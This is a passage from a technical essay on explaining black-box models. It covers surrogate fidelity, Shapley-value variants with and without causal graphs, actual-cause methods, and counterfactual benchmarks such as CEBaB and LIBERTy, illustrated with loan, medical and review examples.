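ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had received a medium or high score. These counts of scores and outcomes are valid however COMPAS works inside, but people disagree about what they mean. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness, and ProPublica itself reported that black and white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended at similar rates (63% and 59%). Rudin and colleagues found that a model based entirely on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's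 measure, so unequal error rates don't prove that a model uses race.

### Surrogates as toy models

Several philosophers defend surrogates while accepting that they misdescribe black boxes. Fleisher considers the objection that surrogates probably don't provide much understanding of a black box, because they don't compute the same function and sometimes disagree with it. He accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. Molecules do interact, but students who learn the law still come to understand gases better.

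Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods can be useful in the same way. They make the explanation simple enough to grasp, mark unimportant features by giving them no weight, and direct attention to small changes an applicant might actually make. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly answers Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

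The loan surrogate fails as an idealization because it gives no weight to home ownership, the only feature that matters to the model. An idealization has to leave out the right things, and we can't tell from the 90% agreement alone whether it has. Scientists also know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas users of a surrogate often don't know its limits. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important, and that successful uses may be rare for now. People can also deliberately make some explanation methods give misleading results. Fleisher claims only that surrogates have no flaw in principle that would make research on them pointless.

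Several surrogates can imitate a black box equally well while using different features, so they can't all have kept the factors that make a difference. For this reason Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, doesn't think surrogates are idealizations, which on one standard view keep those factors and drop the rest. He compares the simplest surrogates to the "toy models" of science and judges them by what people can do with them. On his account, a person understands a model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do if the inputs were different. The surrogate must approximate the black box reasonably well, and researchers must test it on users. Such tests are uncommon. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies.

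To support what-if reasoning, a surrogate has to match the model on altered applications as well as real ones. For example, a renter might want to know what the bank's model would do if they owned a home. The loan surrogate gets this wrong for 450 of the 500 renters, because it predicts that low earners would still be refused. Páez also accepts that surrogates are inadequate for developers who want to intervene on the algorithm itself.

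We can answer many questions about a model without knowing its algorithm. To find out whether the bank would have approved a renter who owned a home instead, we can change one entry on the application and run the model again. This gives the right answer for both the original model and the two-step one. We can compare error rates between groups, as in Broward County, using only scores and outcomes. An exact surrogate can even settle whether a model ever refuses anyone who earns more than $100,000, because that question is also about outputs.

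For some purposes, an explanation that agrees with the model's outputs may be all people need. Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified if the explanation resembles the reasons a person would give and helps them track the system's behaviour. Even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, according to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*.

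A model's outputs don't show how it reached them, or what will happen if part of the model changes. If a fault left M stuck at 0, the bank's two-step model would become an income test. Even a complete record of its past decisions would not reveal that risk.

### When one language model stands in for another

Outside researchers can't open many of the most widely used language models, so they study open ones and hope that the findings carry over. The open model is a stand-in that nobody has fitted to imitate the closed one, but the same problem arises. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how often agreement between models at one level extends to another. They gave 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, from a benchmark called BoolQ, to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each question they recorded the model's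 log-odds,

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in ℓ as that sentence's attribution. For each pair of models, they calculated r² between the two sets of log-odds and between the two sets of attributions. An r² of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

Chlenski and colleagues found a median agreement of 0.718 on predictions and 0.451 on attributions. Noise doesn't explain the lower figure, since repeating the measurements gave an agreement of at least 0.913. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168. Across all their benchmarks, agreement was higher on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

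It is tempting to conclude that the models agree on the answers but not on the reasons. Part of the gap has a duller cause, however. Any two competent models will tend to have high log-odds when the right answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. An attribution compares a model with itself, before and after a deletion, so this advantage cancels out. The gap nearly disappears among questions with the same right answer, and it reverses among those that both models got right:

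| Questions compared | Median agreement on predictions | Median agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows need some caution because keeping only the questions both models got right narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower r².

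Looking inside the models did not automatically help, because two models can look alike on one internal measure and differ on the one that matters for the answer. The open models had very similar attention patterns, meaning how strongly they draw on each part of the text, with a median agreement of 0.904. Yet one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another model's attributions (0.002). Deleting a sentence changed the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843), but the models agreed much less on how far the change pointed towards yes or no (0.201).

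These results cover multiple-choice tasks but not open-ended writing. They also exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users the necessary probabilities. Deleting a sentence measures the effect of an input but doesn't reveal the mechanism behind that effect.

Averages hide large differences between prompts, so Chlenski and colleagues also tested when a stand-in is reliable. They used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence gave Qwen's answer the strongest support, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. In the rest, it was right 47% of the time. Keeping only the prompts on which the stand-in was most confident did not improve the guesses, for this pair of models or any of the eleven others they tried.

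## Feature attributions with and without a causal graph

A feature attribution is a set of scores dividing a prediction among the model's inputs. LIME takes its scores from the weights of a local surrogate. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Players join the team one at a time, and each receives credit for the amount by which the winnings rise. That amount can depend on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible order. In SHAP, the players are features and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

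Formally, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and v(S) is the output we expect when we know only the features in S.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) lists four properties that recommend this rule. The scores add up to the whole gap, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, features that always contribute equally get equal scores, and averaging two models averages their scores. No other rule has all four. But these properties are stated in terms of v, and the model alone doesn't determine v. A program that needs both income and home ownership can't run on income alone, so somebody has to decide what to enter for the missing feature.

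### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

The bank's model outputs 1 (approval) for applicants who own a home and 0 (refusal) for everyone else. It approves half of all applicants, so its average output is 0.5. For an applicant with a high income and a home, the output is 1, and the scores divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features. Once we know that the applicant owns a home, the output is 1 whatever we enter for income. The scores therefore depend on v(income), the output we expect when we know only that the applicant has a high income.

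One option is to fill in ownership from the conditional distribution, meaning from other high earners. Since 90% of them own homes, v(income) is 0.9. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

income: ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2
ownership: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3.

Another option is to break the dependence between the inputs and draw ownership from the whole population. Then v(income) is 0.5, the same as the average output, so income gets 0 and ownership gets 0.5. Heskes and colleagues call these marginal Shapley values.

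The causal option is to ask what percentage of people would own homes if everyone were given a high income. If income causes ownership, the answer is 90%. If income and ownership only share a cause, such as wealthy parents, the answer stays at 50%.

| How we fill in the missing feature | Income | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if income causes ownership | 0.2 | 0.3 |
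| Causal, if they only share a cause | 0 | 0.5 |

The model, the applicant and the bank's records are the same in every row.

### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional filling gives income an attribution of 0.2 although the model never uses it. This happens because conditional filling makes v depend on income even though the model doesn't. The result is consistent with the property that a feature contributing nothing gets nothing, since that property concerns v. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, still consider the attribution a mistake. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers typed into the program. Changing one typed number doesn't change the others, so they argue that the missing inputs should keep their usual distribution, regardless of how the real features affect each other.

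Lundberg and Lee proposed conditional filling in theory but approximated it with marginal filling because conditional filling is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal filling was the right method, and that researchers who tried to approximate conditional filling more closely were making SHAP worse.

Marginal filling, like LIME's generator, runs the model on unlikely or impossible cases. If the model behaves strangely on them, that behavior will affect the scores.

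Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan needs scores that are true to the model. To test this, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, then followed each ranking to replace up to ten features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking.

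That result follows almost directly from arithmetic. In a linear model, a feature with weight β has a marginal score of β × (value − average), which is exactly how much the output changes when the average replaces the value. The test also measures only the predicted risk, not whether applicants would repay.

A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about any one model. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores spread credit across each group and ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top. The top-ranked genes are still only candidates for laboratory testing, because a gene can score well just by being correlated with one that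 affects the response.

In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from four features of 25,535 people. Body mass index wasn't one of the four, but it still received credit under conditional scoring. Chen and colleagues suggest using this behaviour to detect models that rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that the developers left out. It could also lead to a report that race counted towards a model's decision when the model had no information about race, which is close to the error that Rudin feared from surrogates.

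### Adding causes in the world

Heskes and colleagues object that neither kind of score reflects what causes what. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared its predictions for a day in October 2012 and a day in December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each. Marginal scores explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by the temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and the season affects the temperature.

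Their causal Shapley values use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where f is the model and the intervention happens in the world, so it also changes whatever the features in S cause. Each score then splits into a direct effect, through the model's own use of the feature, and an indirect effect, through other features. In the loan market with an arrow from income to ownership, income's 0.2 is entirely indirect. On the two bike days, the causal scores credited both season and temperature, in different amounts. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, but they left it to future user studies to check whether other people agree.

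Janzing's and Chen's teams call marginal Shapley values "interventional", meaning interventions on the model's inputs, whereas Heskes and colleagues use the word for interventions on the world, such as on borrowers or the weather. A causal Shapley value follows the causal graph up to the model's inputs, then the model's computation from inputs to output. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) explains that replacing the model's output with the real outcome gives a different score, the do-Shapley value. For our applicant's repayment, the do-Shapley value of income is 0.2 (the difference between 0.9 for high earners and 0.7 for everyone) and that of ownership is 0.

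Causal scores depend on the graph being correct. If the arrow ran from ownership to income instead, which the bank can't rule out from its records, income's causal score would fall from 0.2 to 0. Heskes and colleagues ask users for a rough causal order, rather than a full graph, and for a judgement about whether features at the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. Slides by their co-author Bucur (2025) describe later work, including a method by Wang, Zhang and Fu that learns the graph from data using further assumptions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the calculation faster but leaves the effect of a wrong graph to future work.

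Even a correct graph doesn't fully determine the scores. Some researchers average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives our applicant 0.4 for income and 0.1 for ownership, because it assigns income's entire indirect effect to income. Heskes and colleagues show that these "asymmetric" values can be unstable. For a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two coin flips is heads, each flip scores ¼ whenever the output is 1. If we add an arrow of zero strength between the flips, the scores change to 0 and ½.

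Conditional and causal scores tend to differ when a model predicts a cause from its effects. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the example of a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. The two scores are equal for a model that predicts Y, but not for one that predicts X. In the second model, knowing only Y moves the expected output from 0.5 to 0.778 under conditional filling. Under causal filling, the expected output stays at 0.5 and Y receives no attribution, because setting Y does not change M.

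Medical diagnosis often runs in this direction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 is what we'd expect from a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrates, or from a diabetic who ate none. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when breakfast was large, and ordinary Shapley values show large breakfasts counting against diabetes. A reader might conclude that they protect people from it.

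Martin and Haufe address this by setting the other features by intervention while observing the one they are scoring. Fixing the glucose reading by hand cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. That score correctly reflects that breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but not that the model uses breakfast. Under Heskes and colleagues' formula, breakfast would keep its negative score.

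### The warning in SHAP's documentation

SHAP's documentation includes a warning against causal readings that Lundberg wrote with four colleagues at Microsoft. The page is undated, but afairless (2021), in *What I Read*, linked to a copy on the website Towards Data Science in June of that year. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and trained a model to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the equations themselves, they could compare the SHAP values with the true effects:

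| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase |

Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more often. Sales staff offer the biggest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. These patterns are useful for forecasting revenue, and the SHAP values describe the model correctly. But "making correlations transparent does not make them causal", as the article puts it, and a company that treated the SHAP values as advice would harm itself by adding bugs and cancelling discounts.

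The attribution for the economy was correct because the economy was independent of everything else that affected renewal. For advertising, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning. They predicted both advertising and renewal from the features that might affect both, then checked whether the unpredicted parts were related. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). This method doesn't work for bugs or discounts, because the data don't record how much each customer needs the product.

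### Twins who differ in one respect

Gao and Zhao (2025), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, use two paradoxical examples to argue that explanations based on association are inadequate in general. The longer *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (2024) opens with two cases. In one, two independent coin flips W₁ and W₂ are each −1 or 1, and the outcome is Y = W₁ × W₂. Reversing W₁ always reverses Y, but someone who records only W₁ and Y will find no relationship between them. In the other, a video and an unauthorised copy have identical content. An associational method might split the credit equally between them, but all of it belongs to the original.

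Their alternative comes from studies of twins. Imagine that everyone has a twin who gets a fresh random draw of one factor and is otherwise the same. The share of the outcome that the factor explains is

ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 × Var(Y)),

where Y′ is the twin's outcome. If the twins always have the same outcome, ξ is 0, and if they differ as much as strangers do, it is 1.

If income causes ownership, we can measure how much of the variation in the bank's decisions income explains by pairing each applicant with a twin who has a newly drawn income but the same U₂, the background factor that covers influences such as a taste for renting. The twins' incomes differ half the time. When they do, the decisions differ if U₂ is between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of the time. The bank therefore decides differently for 40% of twin pairs, compared with 50% of pairs of strangers, so income explains 0.4 /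 0.5 = 80% of the variation. If we keep income the same and redraw U₂ instead, the decisions differ for 18% of pairs, so U₂ explains 36%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 16% of the variation comes from the interaction between the two factors and counts towards both.

This measure also depends on the causal graph. In the coin example, if neither flip causes the other, each explains 100% of Y. If W₂ is instead W₁ multiplied by a hidden coin flip, the data look the same, but reversing W₁ also reverses W₂ and leaves their product unchanged, so W₁ explains none of Y. If the arrow runs from W₂ to W₁, then W₂ explains none of Y.

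The right graph and unlimited data may not be enough either. The 80% figure depends on the assumption that anyone who would own a home on a low income would also own one on a high income. If those people would instead rent on a high income, the ownership rates in the records can stay at 90% and 10%, but twins with different incomes always get different decisions and income explains 100%. Gao and Zhao assume that such cases don't occur, but acknowledge that this may be false in practice.

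They applied the measure to the incomes of US-born adults in 1994 and 2018, using a graph in which sex and race can affect education and all three can affect income. Depending on the age group, education explained 5.4% to 15.7% of the variation in income, sex explained 1.3% to 9.3%, and race explained little or none. A factor that greatly affects a small group can explain little of the variation in a population, so the result for race is not evidence that race has no effect on anyone's pay. Two other ways of estimating the same quantities gave considerably different results.

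### Actual causes of one decision

Shapley values divide credit among all the features. A different approach looks for the features that made the difference in one case, using a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of a decision if

- the features had these values and the decision happened,
- changing them would have changed the decision, perhaps with some other features held at their actual values, and
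- no smaller part of the set would do.

ReX, the tool that traced a brain-cancer classification to the patient's eyeball, belongs to this tradition. In *MRxaI* (2023), Blake, Chockler and colleagues compared it with other tools on brain scans. They found that most tools that treat the classifier as a black box were unsuitable for the task, but ReX did as well as Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's internals. According to CHAI, reliance on eyes and skulls is a common flaw in such classifiers, and developers responded by removing both from the scans before training. An accurate explanation of a model can therefore be useful because it makes no medical sense, since that shows the model is relying on the wrong features.

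Image tools like ReX generally treat the parts of the input as independent, which doesn't suit loan applications, where one feature can affect another. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) combines a neural network with a causal model of its inputs. In its example, the network gives an applicant with a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow a default risk of 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. Lower expenses would reduce the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high score. Making the cashflow positive doesn't bring the score below the threshold by itself, because for this applicant the causal model's equations then add unsecured debt. If we also hold the debt at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so the negative cashflow is a cause too.

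Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. Strobel and colleagues group many combinations together and calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output for the whole group. If the decision cannot change anywhere within those bounds, the algorithm discards the group. If the decision must change, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again. Strobel and colleagues proved that this method finds every minimal cause and nothing else.

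The algorithm finished every test with up to 28 yes-or-no features within three minutes, whereas trying every combination stopped working beyond 20 features. With 34 features, the algorithm always ran out of time. Network size mattered much less than the number of features. Of the 115 completed runs, 69% had more than one minimal cause and 18% had none.

They also explained a network that flags households receiving US food benefits for error reviews, using a causal model based on the programme's regulations. The median household had 23 causes. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median to 50, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious according to the causal model. The guarantee of completeness assumes that the causal model is correct, so a wrong arrow in it would produce wrong causes. Even a correct list of 23 causes may not help a household much in understanding the network's decision.

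### From the model's reasons to claims about the world

Suppose an explanation tool shows that a sepsis warning depended mostly on low blood pressure. The tool has shown only that the model used the blood pressure reading. CHAI points out that a clinician will naturally think that sepsis made the patient's blood pressure drop, which may be true but doesn't follow from the tool's output.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations can't make this step safe. They use "reliability" to mean agreement between a model's predictions and real outcomes. Neither reliability nor faithfulness involves comparing how the model works with how the world works.

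The problem is sometimes easy to catch. Oh and Jin describe networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the left and right markers on the images, and explanation tools correctly showed this. The markers predicted the infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

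More testing won't expose a false clue that accompanies the disease everywhere. If sick patients always lie differently on the table, a model that uses their position will make the same predictions in every hospital as a model that uses signs of disease. Researchers could distinguish the models with a single sick patient who lies like a healthy one, but the records contain no such patient. They would have to obtain such a case, for example by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone identically, which requires already knowing something about the disease and how patients come to be positioned.

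Oh and Jin then imagine two models that match the phenomenon on every possible input, though only one reaches the answer by the same steps as nature. Both can have faithful explanations, so even with such an explanation, a scientist who has one of the models can't tell whether its steps are nature's. The bank's one-step and two-step models are a similar pair. This supports a narrower conclusion than the X-ray cases do. If the inputs include combinations set by experiment, a perfect model also gets the effect of each input right, and only the steps in between remain unknown.

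Oh and Jin accept that explanations of reliable models can suggest hypotheses, as long as scientists check them against independent theory or experiments. They also consider models built to follow the real causal arrows. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe the world, but only because the developers used other evidence to find the arrows and then built them in. This constraint can stop a model from using a patient's position in place of signs of disease, but the model may still carry out each step in a way that is nothing like what happens in a patient.

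## Explanations fitted to experiments on a model

An analyst can change a black box's inputs or surroundings without altering the model itself, then fit an explanation to how the model's behaviour changes. LIME partly does this when it deletes words from an email, but it chooses the surrogate that best matches the black box on average over thousands of variants. Other methods treat each change as an experiment and judge an explanation by how well it predicts the result.

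### Experiments on agents

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind experimented on small agents, programs that choose actions in an environment. They trained the agents on grid-world puzzles and asked six questions that they could not answer just by watching the agents.

| Question | From watching | After a manipulation |
|---|---|---|
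| Does the agent head for the reward or follow some other cue? | Agents A and B both find it about 99% of the time | With the reward placed independently of the floor type, A finds it about half the time and B 99.6% |
| Does the agent remember a sign, or keep track by walking along one wall? | Both agents end up in the right place at least 97% of the time | Pushed to the opposite wall, one still succeeds 99.6% of the time and the other at most 11% |
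| Can the agent find a reward anywhere in the room? | Both succeed at least 96% of the time | With the reward in the north, one succeeds 98.5% of the time and the other 23% |
| An agent took a red reward. Would it have done so if the other gate had been open? | One run only | Probably yes (99%), judging by similar agents |
| Which of two agents leads, and which copies? | 50–50 | If red is pushed left and blue goes right, blue is probably the leader (82%) |
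| Does a closed door make the agent fetch the key? | Both reach the reward at least 97% of the time | A fetches the key 99.8% of the time if the door is closed and 51% if it is open; B nearly always fetches it |

In the first puzzle, the agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right to reach a reward pill. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained in mazes where one kind of floor always meant that the pill was on the left and the other that it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations. To find out whether the pill's position affects where an agent goes, Déletang and colleagues moved the pill at random and used the same formula that gave 0.70 in the loan market:

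P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(goes left | floor, pill left) × P(floor),

where the sum runs over the two kinds of floor. An agent that ignores the pill and follows the floor will go left on one floor and right on the other, so the formula gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. Agent A's figure was 0.536, and agent B's was 0.996. Watching the original mazes can't supply both terms of the sum, because a pill on the left never appears there with the "wrong" floor.

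The question about the gates is different because the analysts assumed they could not rerun the agent. They predicted its choice from two other agents, one trained to collect red rewards and the other to collect green ones. The answer depends on the unknown agent resembling one of these two, and no experiment on the unknown agent can confirm it.

Moving the pill showed that agent A was not following it, but to find out what A followed instead, someone had to suspect that the floor mattered, which was easy in a maze with two kinds of floor. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that they don't know how to automate it. Their explanations also refer to pills and floors, not to anything inside the network.

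### Reviews edited by people

A pill is easy to move, but the quality of the food in a restaurant review is a concept that the writer may express anywhere in the text. Suppose a classifier f reads a review x and outputs a probability for each star rating. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the causal effect of changing a concept C to the value c′ as

E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x),

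where U = u means that the rest of the situation behind the review stays the same. The first term is the classifier's expected output on the review that the same diner would have written if, say, the food had been bad. Nobody has that review, so they estimate the effect as f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is an edited version of the original. Averaging over many reviews gives the concept's overall effect on the classifier.

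Paid crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit changed one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, which brought the total to 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then gave each text a star rating, so a concept's effect on human raters can be compared with its effect on a classifier. When the food went from bad to good, the human ratings rose by 1.84 stars on average, and those of BERT, a small language model trained to predict them, rose by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT should give 1.42 as the effect of service, even though that exaggerates how much service matters to people.

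Abraham and colleagues tested how well explanation methods could predict how BERT's output would change when a review was edited, without seeing the edited review. They scored each predicted change on its direction, its size, and its overall distance from the actual change, with lower scores being better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction | Size | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
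| Random guess | Subtracts one random output from another | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | Runs BERT on a real review that has the desired concepts | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with and without the concept value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple surrogate to the four concepts | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from BERT's internal state | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
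| CausaLM | Retrains the network to ignore the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along an internal direction linked to the concept | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the output among concepts by Shapley values | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Matching, a simple baseline, scored best on size and nearly best on direction. TCAV was no better than random at predicting direction, and ConceptSHAP was worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because matching and S-Learner were given the specific change to predict (from bad food to good, for instance), while TCAV and ConceptSHAP were not. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt TCAV and ConceptSHAP, since TCAV originally counted how many inputs a concept pushes towards a class. The results therefore show that these two methods don't answer this particular what-if question, which is a problem for anyone who reads their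 scores that way.

The edits are imperfect too. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The benchmark treats the difference as the effect of no longer mentioning a bad ambiance, although the edit reverses the whole verdict and raises the rating from one star to five. In 176 cases, the same review was edited twice with the same goal. Most of these pairs received ratings within one star of each other, so the noise is usually modest, but one star is about the size of the effect of service on human ratings.

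### Counterfactuals from an invented world

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid human edits by generating texts from causal models they define themselves. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants. Equations with random noise determine each applicant's traits, such as gender, race, education and work experience, and GPT-4o writes the statement from these values, a template and a short character sketch. To see what the applicant would have written with a different gender, they change the gender, recalculate everything it affects, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same noise, template and sketch. They turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's writing so that nothing else changes. This is the same counterfactual calculation as in the loan market, with a language model as the last equation.

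The other datasets contain interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence, and medical forum posts, used to predict a disease. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They measured average error the way Abraham and colleagues did, and also "order-faithfulness", how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
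|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept internally (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The edits ranked effects about as well as chance. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) had earlier tested both approaches on the restaurant reviews, where, according to Toker and colleagues, the language model's edits beat matching. They think this happened because people and language models both change as few words as possible when they edit, so imitating human editors scored well on the restaurant benchmark.

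The result for edits can be read more favourably, because this method runs the real model on the edited text and so can't be wrong about how the model responds to that text. All of its error comes from edited text that differs from what the equations would produce. A language model asked to change an applicant's gender can't determine exactly how gender affects education in an invented world, whereas matching picks from real examples of that world. If a rejected applicant wants to know whether the model reacted to the word "she", changing only that word is the right experiment. Predicting the model's output if she had been born male also requires a causal model of society.

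Toker and colleagues also compared the models' responses with the effects in the equations. For job applicants, changing age had an effect of 0.913 on the true outcome but only 0.355 on GPT-4o's predictions. They suggest the gap arises because developers train such models to downplay demographic traits, but they didn't test that explanation. GPT-4o had never trained on the invented data, so there was little reason for its responses to match the equations. It also responded to a nurse's race more strongly than the equations specified (0.724 against 0.484), and more than any other model did.

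### Surrogates that copy responses to edits

We can also train a surrogate on the results of these experiments. In the earlier example, the bank approves homeowners and the surrogate approves high earners, and they agree on 90% of real applications. If we change the ownership entry on all 1,000 applications and leave the incomes alone, all of the bank's decisions flip but none of the surrogate's do, so they agree on only 10% of the edited applications. A surrogate trained on both the real and the edited applications would have to use ownership to match the bank's decisions.

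Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did this with the restaurant reviews. Their surrogate P starts as a copy of the black box N and learns to satisfy two conditions:

P(x) ≈ N(x)
P(x, "set C to c′") ≈ N(x̃)

A model P, trained to explain another model N, should match N's output on the original review, which is ordinary fidelity. Given that review and a label for a change, P should also predict what N would output on the edited review. After training, P can predict the effect of a change without anyone writing the edit.

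For BERT, the lowest overall error of any earlier method was 0.74. The proxy reduced this to 0.45 when trained on human edits, but only to 0.63 when trained on other real reviews that matched the desired concepts. Two reviews can have the same labels for food, service, ambiance and noise and still differ in price or in how demanding the diner was. If these differences correlate with the labelled concepts, the proxy will attribute their effects to those concepts. Human edits reduce this confounding only to the extent that editors leave everything else unchanged.

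A second version of the proxy reserves part of its internal state for each concept, so that copying that part from another review has the same effect as editing the concept in the text. This shows where the proxy stores "service", but not where the original model stores it or whether it stores it in one place. Tests on edited inputs also can't distinguish the bank's one-step model from its two-step one.

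Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy instead of the original, since it predicts ratings about as well. The same network would then produce both the prediction and the explanation. The two would still not match perfectly. For a proxy of GPT-2, the overall error fell only from 0.41 to 0.36 when it explained itself, because it responded differently to simulated and real edits.

The surrogate in *DiConStruct* (2024) is a structural causal model with an explicit graph, whose variables are named concepts and the black box's score. It imitates a black box that outputs a probability, and it gives every concept an attribution for each case. The method requires the concepts to explain the black box's behaviour fully. If a fraud detector relied on the time of day and the concepts left it out, the surrogate would have to imitate the detector using other concepts that vary with the time. An analyst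 also needs different evidence for the two kinds of arrows in the graph, because those among concepts describe the world and those into the score describe the black box.

### Separating causes of a prediction from its correlates

Sometimes nobody can produce realistic edits. Changing the shape of a bird's wing in a photograph without changing its pattern is difficult, for example. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, instead look for causes in a collection of unaltered images. People label each image with named features, the black box makes its predictions, and an algorithm called FCI searches for a causal graph that fits the pattern of correlations. The analyst tells FCI only that a prediction can't affect what is in the image. Each feature can then have one of four relationships to the prediction:

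| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| Feature ↔ prediction | Something unlabelled affects both |
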